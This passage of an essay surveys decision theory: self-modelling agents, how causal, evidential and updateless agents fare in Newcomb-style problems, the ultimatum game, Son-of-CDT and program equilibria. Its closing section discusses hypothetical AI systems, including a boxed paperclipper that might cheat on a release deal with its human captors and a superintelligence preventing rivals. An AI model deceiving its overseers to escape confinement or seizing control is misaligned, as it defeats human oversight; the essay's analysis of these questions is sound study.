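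The self-unaware oracle could also reach an accurate forecast by trial and error. If its operators kept retraining it to predict the latest attendance, its forecasts would be 900, 450, 675, 562.5 and so on, gradually approaching 600. Repeated feedback can therefore replace a self-model in this case, but it wouldn't help with a forecast that the oracle makes only once. It would also fail if the public reacted more strongly, for example if each extra forecast visitor kept two people at home, because each correction would then be larger than the last.

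The oracle that publishes 600 needs very little self-knowledge, just a variable for its own forecast.

### Expanding a self-model on demand

A richer self-model leads to a regress, because a model of the agent would have to include the agent's model, which includes the agent again. John Wentworth has remarked that an agent must expand such a model only as needed, which programmers call lazy evaluation. For example, a program can define the list of all whole numbers but calculate only the ones it uses. Similarly, an agent can store a reference to itself and work out a detail when a decision depends on it.

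The agent never stores the complete model, so the model's size is no longer an obstacle, but computing parts of it can still take too long. An agent can expand its self-model to find out how much heat its processor gives off in a minute of calculation. But if it tries to find out what it is about to decide by simulating its whole decision, the simulation reaches the same question and starts another simulation. The agent has to stop somewhere and treat its decision as an unknown, as functional decision theory (FDT) does.

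### What would force an agent to model itself

None of the theorems requires an agent to represent itself as the thing making the decisions. By Nayebi's principle, a self-model becomes necessary only when the tasks depend on facts about the agent. Suppose a machine shuts down when its processor overheats, and two histories end with the same observation, but the machine has been calculating hard in one and resting in the other. If a shutdown is likely in the first and unlikely in the second, a machine that bets well on whether it will shut down must keep track of how hard it has been working. But it could do this with a single number, without representing that number as a fact about itself.

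Playing against copies requires more of an agent. If it sometimes plays against its twin and sometimes against a stranger who behaves differently, it must distinguish the two cases to predict well. Low regret guarantees that the agent's predictions are correct, but not that it has the correct explanation for them. An agent can cooperate with its twin because it falsely believes that its own move causes the twin's, as the non-embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues does.

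Robustness to changes in the agent itself might require a more extensive model. Richens and Everitt proved that a robust agent must have a causal model of the process that generates its data. If the changes included sensor faults, the agent would plausibly need to know how its sensors produce their readings. Extending this to faults in the agent's reasoning would take a new proof, since it is unclear what standard of performance to apply to an agent whose decision procedure is damaged. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* model their own actions, but only because their definition requires it. Systems that rewrite their own code are a more natural test, because their success depends directly on predicting what their changed versions will do.

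## What causal, evidential and updateless agents earn in worked decision problems

An agent with no model of itself can still face a predictor that has a model of it. Newcomb's problem is the usual example, and CDT and EDT lead to different choices in it. In some other problems with predictors, CDT and EDT lead to the same choice, and an agent following either earns far less than an updateless agent.

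### Three problems where the agent learns something before it acts

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller without money will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes her to town. The driver wants $1,000 from her when they reach a cash machine, but he can't make her pay. He gives her a lift only if he predicts that she will. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and his predictions are right 99% of the time, whatever her policy. Her two policies are worth:

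- pay in town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- don't pay in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A CDT agent that reaches town doesn't pay, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent doesn't pay either. It already knows it is safe, so refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left it behind. The driver foresees this and usually leaves both agents in the desert. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before the driver arrived, so it pays.

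Gibbard and Harper proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, and that she is right 99% of the time. The two policies that matter are worth:

- take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
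- take both boxes in any case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT now makes the same choice as CDT, because an agent that can see the money learns nothing about the contents of the box from its choice. This is why the evidential agents studied by Everitt and colleagues refused to look inside. Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. With these numbers, adding $1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the same payoffs.

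In a counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows all this. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse, since the coin has already landed and paying gets them nothing. A UDT agent pays. This is harder to accept than paying the driver, because the hitchhiker who pays is alive, whereas the agent that pays here is simply $100 poorer.

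The table gives each theory's choice and its expected payoff before the agent observes anything. FDT appears in the version that chooses between policies.

| Theory | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Doesn't pay: $10,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Doesn't pay: $0 |
| EDT | Doesn't pay: $10,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Doesn't pay: $0 |
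| UDT and FDT | Pays: $989,010 | Takes only box B if full: $990,010 | Pays: $4,950 |

### Separating updatelessness from the choice of counterfactual

Unlike CDT, UDT chooses whole policies and treats the predictor's forecast as dependent on its choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates these two differences by adding variables for the mechanisms behind an agent's choices to an ordinary causal graph. The question one asks of the graph can then be updateless or not, as well as causal or evidential.

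Updatelessness alone doesn't make a causal agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent compares whole policies, but the predictor has already examined it. The agent gives some probability q to the predictor having concluded that it would pay. Its choice can't cause q to change, so the policies are worth:

- pay: 0.5 × $10,000q − $50
- refuse: 0.5 × $10,000q

Refusing is better by $50 for every q. The causal agent would pay only if it could choose its policy before the predictor examined it.

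*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes XOR Blackmail, a problem case for evidential reasoning. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites. Both agents have updated on the letter, so they disagree only because they use different kinds of counterfactual.

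An evidential agent could also avoid paying by choosing a policy in advance. If 1% of houses have termites, homeowners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $10,000. Those who would refuse get the letter only if they have termites, but refusing doesn't make termites more likely.

The next table combines the two choices. In the causal rows, the predictor has already made the forecast.

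| How the agent evaluates options | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Counterfactual mugging | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, after observing | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Causal, whole policy | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential, after observing | Only box B | Both boxes | Refuse | Pay |
| Evidential, whole policy | Only box B | Only box B if full | Pay | Refuse |

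UDT and FDT make the choices in the last row. A simple evidential agent that chose policies would still differ from FDT by refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion case.

### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

A defender of CDT can reply that nobody meets Newcomb's predictor in real life. A CDT agent also doesn't voluntarily lose money in Newcomb's problem, since it leaves with $1,000 and would never pay more than that to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a situation in which a CDT agent could keep its money but chooses an option that loses some of it to someone else, who therefore has a reason to set the situation up.

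In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

A CDT buyer starts with some beliefs about the prediction. Let p₀ be the probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Buying that box appears to be worth at least

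0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

But the box a buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so the purchase is really worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The CDT buyer agrees with the second figure as soon as it has paid. An EDT buyer uses that figure from the start, so it buys nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step that turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. A CDT agent treats its future choice like any other event, so it expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays the $0.20, though it could have kept its money by turning down both offers.

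*Frustration and Delay* uses a similar difference between present and future choices to build a case where a CDT agent turns down a free $1,000. The agent can choose between two boxes now, or take the $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box the agent will end up with.

These cases are awkward for CDT because the simplest argument for taking both boxes is that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that a particular alternative would have been better. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Paying $0.20 on Monday violates the principle for sequences, because turning down both offers is certain to be better.

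### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller can read its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

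A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict would make money by choosing a box at random. However, orthodox CDT never requires the buyer to toss the coin, and allows it only when both boxes look equally good. The seller could also empty the boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss a coin, and tossing it would then be the wrong choice under CDT.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, questions whether CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options using the buyer's beliefs before deliberation, whereas Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. No option in the Adversarial Offer does, because a buyer about to choose one box would expect the money to be in the other, and a buyer about to decline would expect money in both.

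Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus shows how such a buyer might deliberate. Death has predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. The man values his life at $1,000. The more confident he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. He stops deliberating when he assigns a probability of 0.5005 to staying, because the two options then look equally good. Death's predictions are perfect, so the man dies either way, and about half the time he also pays $1 to flee.

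In the Adversarial Offer, Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can predict it, Schwarz suggests that CDT may recommend nothing, and so doesn't recommend the losing purchase. This defence is less useful to an engineer than to a philosopher, because a machine will do something even when its theory makes no recommendation.

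Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent picks one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor arranges the money so that CDT always recommends swapping. If the predictor is infallible, the swap always leaves the agent $60 poorer overall. Schwarz answers that the set-up favours EDT agents, because the box they pick contains $0, while the box a CDT agent picks contains −$100.

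Another option is to modify CDT so that the agent follows on Tuesday the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids paying the $0.20 but doesn't prevent the loss in the original offer, where there is only one decision. It also makes the agent's choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy it would have committed to just before its first decision, it takes one box only because it had to decide about the peppermint before the scan.

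A more promising modification has the agent consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. Each box looks bad under some distribution, so the agent buys neither, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It does seem to count against versions that rely on an agent's initial beliefs, but someone can accept this without accepting one-boxing.

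### Fair problems

Philosophers call the argument from earnings "Why ain'cha rich?", as the dialogue *Newcomb University* notes. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this argument, and measure a theory by the average utility an agent would get if it faced the same problem repeatedly.

Comparing theories by what their agents earn is difficult because any theory can do badly in a world hostile to it. If mind police executed everyone who followed FDT, a CDT agent would live longer, but this would not show which theory gives better advice. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* objects that it is easy to devise problems that punish FDT agents and spare CDT agents.

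Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but the mind police case is not. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly assumes that the predictor can simulate what the agent does but doesn't know which decision theory it uses.

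*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) argues that every decision theory is beaten by another theory on some problem, even if only fair problems count. For any theory XDT, one could imagine a problem with $1,000 in whichever of two boxes XDT doesn't recommend. All agents face the same boxes, and those who follow XDT earn $1,000 less than those who choose the other box. A defender of XDT could deny that this is fair, since the contents of the boxes depend on XDT's advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that their own case differs because their CDT buyer could have declined and kept its money.

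An agent may also face problems that are not fair. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Agents who would take one box in the original do worse in this case. The case is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz argues that it is no more far-fetched than the original, and that we can't say which an agent is more likely to face without knowing more about the world.

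### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT does badly even by its own standard. In his main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have left that box empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never meet another predictor or agent.

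FDT recommends the left box because, if the agent's procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the right box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. The left box is the better policy unless the agent considers that death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

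MacAskill thinks this recommendation is absurd, because the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT agents follow this principle in Bomb and take the right box.

Demski replied in the comments that an agent that objects to the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then calls the bet irrational. He believes that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents end up in it, and should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process. Almost nobody who would take the left box ever sees a bomb in it. "UDT gets the most utility" then means exactly that UDT's policy has the highest expected value according to its prior.

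MacAskill objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who starts out believing she prefers avocado sandwiches, then discovers that she prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on information, so even judged by the prior, "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado". Choosing a policy by the prior differs from ordinary updating only when something else in the world, such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do in situations it is not in.

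One commenter argued that if the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A purely selfish agent could reason that its choice matters only if it is real, and take the right box. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and can't mark one copy as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not to an AI, which doesn't need such selfish values.

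MacAskill also doubts that FDT's payoffs are well defined, because there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. For example, if a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't, whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country. Demski accepts that FDT needs an account of this, though he thinks CDT has a similar problem with its own counterfactuals.

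### Whether CDT and EDT share a measure of performance

*On Functional Decision Theory* argues that success depends on when one measures it. People who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers who saw the same thing in the transparent box, whether it held a million dollars or was empty. One-boxers do better overall only because more of them see a full box.

Schwarz adds a case called Procreation, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. However, his comparison includes only people who exist. If sons inherit their fathers' theory, CDT families die out after one generation, and a measure that counted the sons who were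 never born could favour FDT.

Oesterheld has argued that CDT and EDT lack a shared performance metric, as Newcomb's problem illustrates. An evidential measure compares the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, and one-boxers earn more. A causal measure compares what each person earned with what they would have earned from the same boxes by making the other choice. By that measure, every two-boxer gained $1,000 and every one-boxer gave up $1,000. Each theory does better by its own measure, as with the measurements of optimisation in bits. MacAskill says that the dispute is about what "expected utility" means, so neither side can use expected utility as neutral evidence.

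Demski argues that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, both would choose FDT over their own theory in many of these cases, while an FDT agent would choose FDT. This counts against CDT and EDT as rules to build into a machine. But a theory isn't good just because an agent using it would choose it again. An agent that always picks whatever comes first in the alphabet would choose "alphabetical decision theory" over its rivals.

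Schwarz suggests that an engineer could change the agent's values instead of its decision theory. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own has a causal reason to stay silent. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never comes up. Only a designer who is free to choose the agent's values can use this approach, because the altruistic prisoner no longer pursues the original goal.

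### Updatelessness as a commitment

MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, applies causal reasoning to dispositions and rules as well as acts. Under it, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* excludes dispositions and the programming of AI systems from decision theory altogether. One commenter called this an attempt to win by definition.

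The proposal to explain updateless behaviour as cooperation with one's past self doesn't change the decision theory. Almost everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind herself to pay, if she can, before she meets the driver. One could make a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The hitchhiker in town can then admit that paying gets her nothing and pay anyway, because she is keeping a commitment her earlier self made. In Bomb, a person who takes the left box is unlucky, but she is following a policy that was almost certain to save her $100. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past.

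The commitment replaces only the updateless part of UDT. The agent still needs a causal, evidential or logical account of what would follow from each commitment. This fits the table of four cases above, where evaluating whole policies changed the evidential agent's choices but did not change the causal agent's once the predictor had made the forecast.

In the peppermint example, it matters when the agent made the commitment. A commitment made last Thursday covers only predictions made since then, and CDT gives the agent no reason to honour it for earlier ones. UDT avoids this limit by reasoning from the prior, before any observation. Under the proposal, the agent similarly considers what it would have committed to if it had thought of the problem in advance.

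The difference matters if the counterfactual mugger replaces his coin with a distant digit of pi. Once the agent knows the digit, it knows it could never have won the $10,000, so under global CDT it sees no benefit in being disposed to pay. The general commitment still applies, because the agent would have agreed to pay before it knew the digit.

Whether anyone can keep such a commitment is an empirical question. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that their buyer can't bind itself on Monday, and they consider this realistic for humans. But a programmer can write the policy into a machine, which then pays the driver and the mugger. Its expected payoffs are the same whether its designer describes it as following UDT or as a CDT agent keeping a promise.

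## How decision theory affects power over other agents

The competitive sense of "must", in which agents without a good decision theory lose to agents that have one, is mostly about rivals. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain from the agent it predicts, a rival can adapt its demands to whoever it is dealing with. Yudkowsky has defended an extreme version of the competitive claim, in which an agent following logical decision theory (LDT) can take almost everything from a CDT agent.

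### The ultimatum game

In a game played only once, a Proposer offers a Responder a split of $10. They divide the money that way if the Responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* treats this as a model of bargaining where no market sets the price. For example, if a used car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer, a sale creates $3,000 of value, but they get none of it unless they agree on how to split it.

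Suppose that each player knows the other's algorithm and that offers are in whole cents. A CDT Responder accepts one cent because a cent is better than nothing. An EDT Responder accepts it too, because once an offer has arrived, refusing it is no longer evidence of a better one. An LDT Responder considers that the Proposer has reasoned about the Responder's policy. If that policy is to refuse anything below $9.99, a CDT Proposer that simulates the Responder will find that lower offers earn nothing and offering $9.99 earns a cent.

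| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| LDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| CDT | LDT | $0.01 | $9.99 |
| LDT | LDT | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |

Against a CDT agent, the LDT agent gets $9.99 in either role. Two CDT agents who took turns as Proposer would average $5 each.

When two LDT agents meet and both insist on $9.99, their demands add up to $19.98 and they both get nothing. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution to this case. Yudkowsky's informal suggestion is that the Responder should accept any offer it considers fair, and refuse lower offers just often enough that they don't benefit the Proposer. If $5 is fair, it accepts a lower offer q with probability

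P(accept) = (5 ÷ (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of exactly 1, the Proposer would expect $5 whatever it offered. The extra 0.01 makes lower offers slightly worse for the Proposer. The next table compares this rule with human acceptance rates from one experiment, which Arbital also reports.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
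| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

The rule costs money, since a Responder offered $4 expects only $3.33. But a Responder that refused everything below $5 would get nothing from a Proposer who sincerely believed that $4.99 was fair. A Proposer can use the same method against a machine that accepts only $9 or more. If the Proposer offers $9 at most 55% of the time, the machine averages no more than $4.95, so nobody gains by building one.

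People punish low offers more severely than the rule requires, and they behave nothing like the CDT Responder. They are much more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter didn't let the Proposer offer more. Arbital suggests that people behave as if they knew that others were reasoning about them. That would fit the data, but people may instead have formed a habit of refusing bad offers through repeated dealings, where refusing leads to better offers later.

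### Yudkowsky and Cohen

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, the AI researcher Michael Cohen wrote that he was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would be good enough to secure humanity's future. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that an LDT agent could "take all of a CDT agent's marbles", for instance by predictably refusing any offer below $9.99. He thought CDT might be acceptable in a first system with a limited task, as long as the system thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely rewrite itself.

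Cohen asked why an agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't foresee the problem. If no rival existed yet, it would have time to become unexploitable before one appeared. Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent would rewrite itself, but that the result, which he called Son-of-CDT, would be just as easy to exploit.

### Why CDT doesn't turn itself into UDT

A CDT agent judges a rewrite of itself as it judges any other act, by what the rewrite would cause. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday and will face two versions of Newcomb's problem on Friday. The predictor in one version will scan the agent on Tuesday, and the predictor in the other scanned it on Sunday. A rewrite on Monday can cause the Tuesday predictor to fill box B, so the agent rewrites itself to take one box in that version. The rewrite can't affect Sunday's scan, so the agent rewrites itself to take both boxes in the other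 version.

Son-of-CDT is this mixed rule. UDT would take one box from each predictor, so the CDT agent expects to lose $1,000 by installing UDT.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the ultimatum game. The LDT agent has predicted that the CDT agent will build a successor that gives in, so it has decided to refuse less than $9.99 from the CDT agent. The CDT agent treats this decision, like the scan on Sunday, as a fact that no rewrite can change. A successor that gives in will get a cent and one that holds out will get nothing, so the CDT agent builds one that gives in.

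The argument requires the CDT agent to be almost certain that its rival will ignore how the successor is built. Let r be the probability that building a stubborn successor, which refuses less than $5, would cause the rival to settle for an even split. The stubborn successor earns $5r on average, compared with $0.01 for the compliant one, so it is the better choice whenever r is above 0.002, or one in 500.

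A rival that doesn't exist yet might well reason about the CDT agent's successor. Yudkowsky assumes that the rival would reason about the original CDT agent instead, however late the rival was built. But if the successor really is stubborn, a rival that ignores this gets nothing when it could have had $5. The LDT agent's advantage therefore comes from both sides expecting the successor to give in.

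### Cohen's replies

Cohen objected that Son-of-CDT isn't well defined. He argued that if it meant every agent that came into existence after a CDT agent, LDT agents would have to treat everyone as a victim, because some human has presumably followed CDT already. He asked whether an LDT system would be offered one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT.

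Cohen was not convinced, because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects. If it could build a successor that LDT agents would treat fairly, it would. His argument seems right for rivals that respond to the successor's design, but it doesn't help with a rival that has already decided what to do, which is the case where Yudkowsky's claim is strongest.

Another participant pointed out that the LDT agent has to know where its opponent came from. A successor could hide its history or pretend that it had always followed LDT. Suppose the LDT agent assigns probability h to its opponent being a disguised Son-of-CDT that would give in, and otherwise expects it to accept nothing worse than an even split. Demanding $9.99 is then worth $9.99h on average, and proposing an even split is worth $5. Demanding $9.99 is better only if h is above 0.5005, so the disguise only has to keep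 h below about one half.

Hiding might be difficult if the rival is powerful enough. In an older LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that a superintelligence might work out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate history until its opponent was built. Others objected that physics may include true randomness, and that the superintelligence couldn't learn its own location from a simulation of the whole universe.

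Cohen also replied that a first superintelligence could prevent any rival from being built. He argued that an AI can't be counted as a success until it is able to do this, and that a better decision theory adds nothing once it is. This would make the competitive claim irrelevant on Earth, but the AI might still meet a rival built by another civilisation. The commenters on LessWrong imagined an alien AI that modifies itself to start a war, even a mutually destructive one, with any descendant of a CDT agent that doesn't hand over 99% of its resources. Under CDT, handing them over is the better choice, because keeping 1% is better than a war.

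Human blackmail has the same structure. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of Stormy, who knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. Donald would rather pay her than have it made public, and because she knows this, she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her even though doing so would hurt him, she would leave him alone. Philosophers usually say that Donald would benefit from being irrational. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* instead describes a reputation for refusing blackmail as a reputation for following a particular rational algorithm. Either way, the reputation protects Donald only if Stormy knows about it before she decides.

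### Programs that read each other's source code

Researchers have proved that knowing another agent's algorithm can lead to cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it cooperates or defects. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

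The simplest cooperative program compares its source code with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described this approach in 1984. A pair of these programs is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment.

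FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes programs of this kind, called modal agents because the proofs about them use a modal logic of provability. Bárász and colleagues developed the work at a MIRI workshop.

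Two FairBots each need a proof about the other before they cooperate, so it is not obvious what they will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that they cooperate. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable, so both programs cooperate and get 2. The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take $5, but here it leads to the better outcome.

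FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. As long as its proof system proves only truths, nobody can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, which would leave it with 0. If one of two players using FairBot switches to a program that defects, that player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The argument doesn't require the programs to have identical code, but the version without resource limits assumes that FairBot can search through all proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the approach to programs with limited resources.

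The result doesn't show that a player needs LDT. If the other program will read the submitted code, submitting FairBot causes it to cooperate, so a CDT player has a causal reason to choose FairBot. DiGiovanni (2023) uses this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* to argue against the idea that CDT agents always defect. They defect in a single game with only two options, but an AI that can make its code readable has many more options.

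### What CDT agents can commit to

DiGiovanni accepts one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but doesn't think it gives an agent a competitive advantage. In his view, competition favours agents that others expect to behave in useful ways, such as refusing to be exploited or keeping agreements. CDT agents can get these benefits by making commitments before others form their expectations.

A commenter replied that if CDT agents commit to acting like LDT agents, then competition favours LDT. DiGiovanni answered that CDT agents would make this commitment only where it causally affects how others treat them. If an agent faces a counterfactual mugging it had no chance to prepare for, paying the $100 just makes it poorer and, if anything, puts it at a disadvantage. The commenter thought that a CDT agent should make a broad commitment early on to cover unexpected cases like this.

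The two disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a CDT agent would have reason to make a broad early commitment. That commitment would leave out only predictions made before it and agents that it can't reach. How much an agent loses by following CDT depends on how many of its dealings involve such predictions or agents.

### Why LDT doesn't guarantee good bargains

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is easier than bargaining, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the ultimatum game, both players prefer many different splits to nothing, but they disagree about which to choose. Players can learn from each other's code that a partner will keep its word, but this doesn't determine whose split they adopt.

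A popular proposal is for everyone to demand a fair share and to refuse unfair offers with a probability that rises with their unfairness, as in Yudkowsky's rule. DiGiovanni argues that this avoids conflict only if nearly all powerful agents adopt it, or if they adapt to the agents that do. Sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee either condition. Two LDT agents may model the situation differently, start from different expectations, or use different shortcuts, so neither can assume that its choice determines the other's.

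Yudkowsky has also proposed that agents approach agreement through offers that get worse for both sides. An agent that considers a payoff of 100 each fair might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other agent, then 96 and 98. If the other agent does the same from its own starting point, they should meet at a deal that is a little wasteful but better than fighting. Neither can gain by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

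DiGiovanni describes why an AI might refuse to take part in a procedure that removes the risk of conflict. Suppose that an AI with hostile goals, called Clippy, expects a friendly AI to back down if there is a serious risk of conflict. Clippy may refuse the procedure because removing that risk would let the friendly AI make a bolder demand. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder than proving what it will do.

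### Why LDT agents aren't kind

Nate Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an LDT agent cooperates only when this gets it more of what it wants. For example, it defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares is responding to people who expect that an AI following LDT would leave humanity a share of the universe because LDT agents cooperate with one another.

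FairBot would cooperate with the rock, since it can easily prove that the rock cooperates, and would get 2 when it could have had 3. An LDT agent may also cooperate with the rock if other agents are watching. In Soares's example, 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 3 from them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2.

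Soares then considers a paperclipper, an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which humans have locked in a box. They offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. They can't fully understand its code, but they think there is a 50% chance that it will honour the deal. Releasing it would then give them a quarter of the universe on average, which may seem better than their alternatives. But they would just as readily release an AI that intended to cheat, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that honoured the deal. The AI has a reason to honour the deal only if the humans can tell whether it intends to cheat and would keep it locked up if it did.

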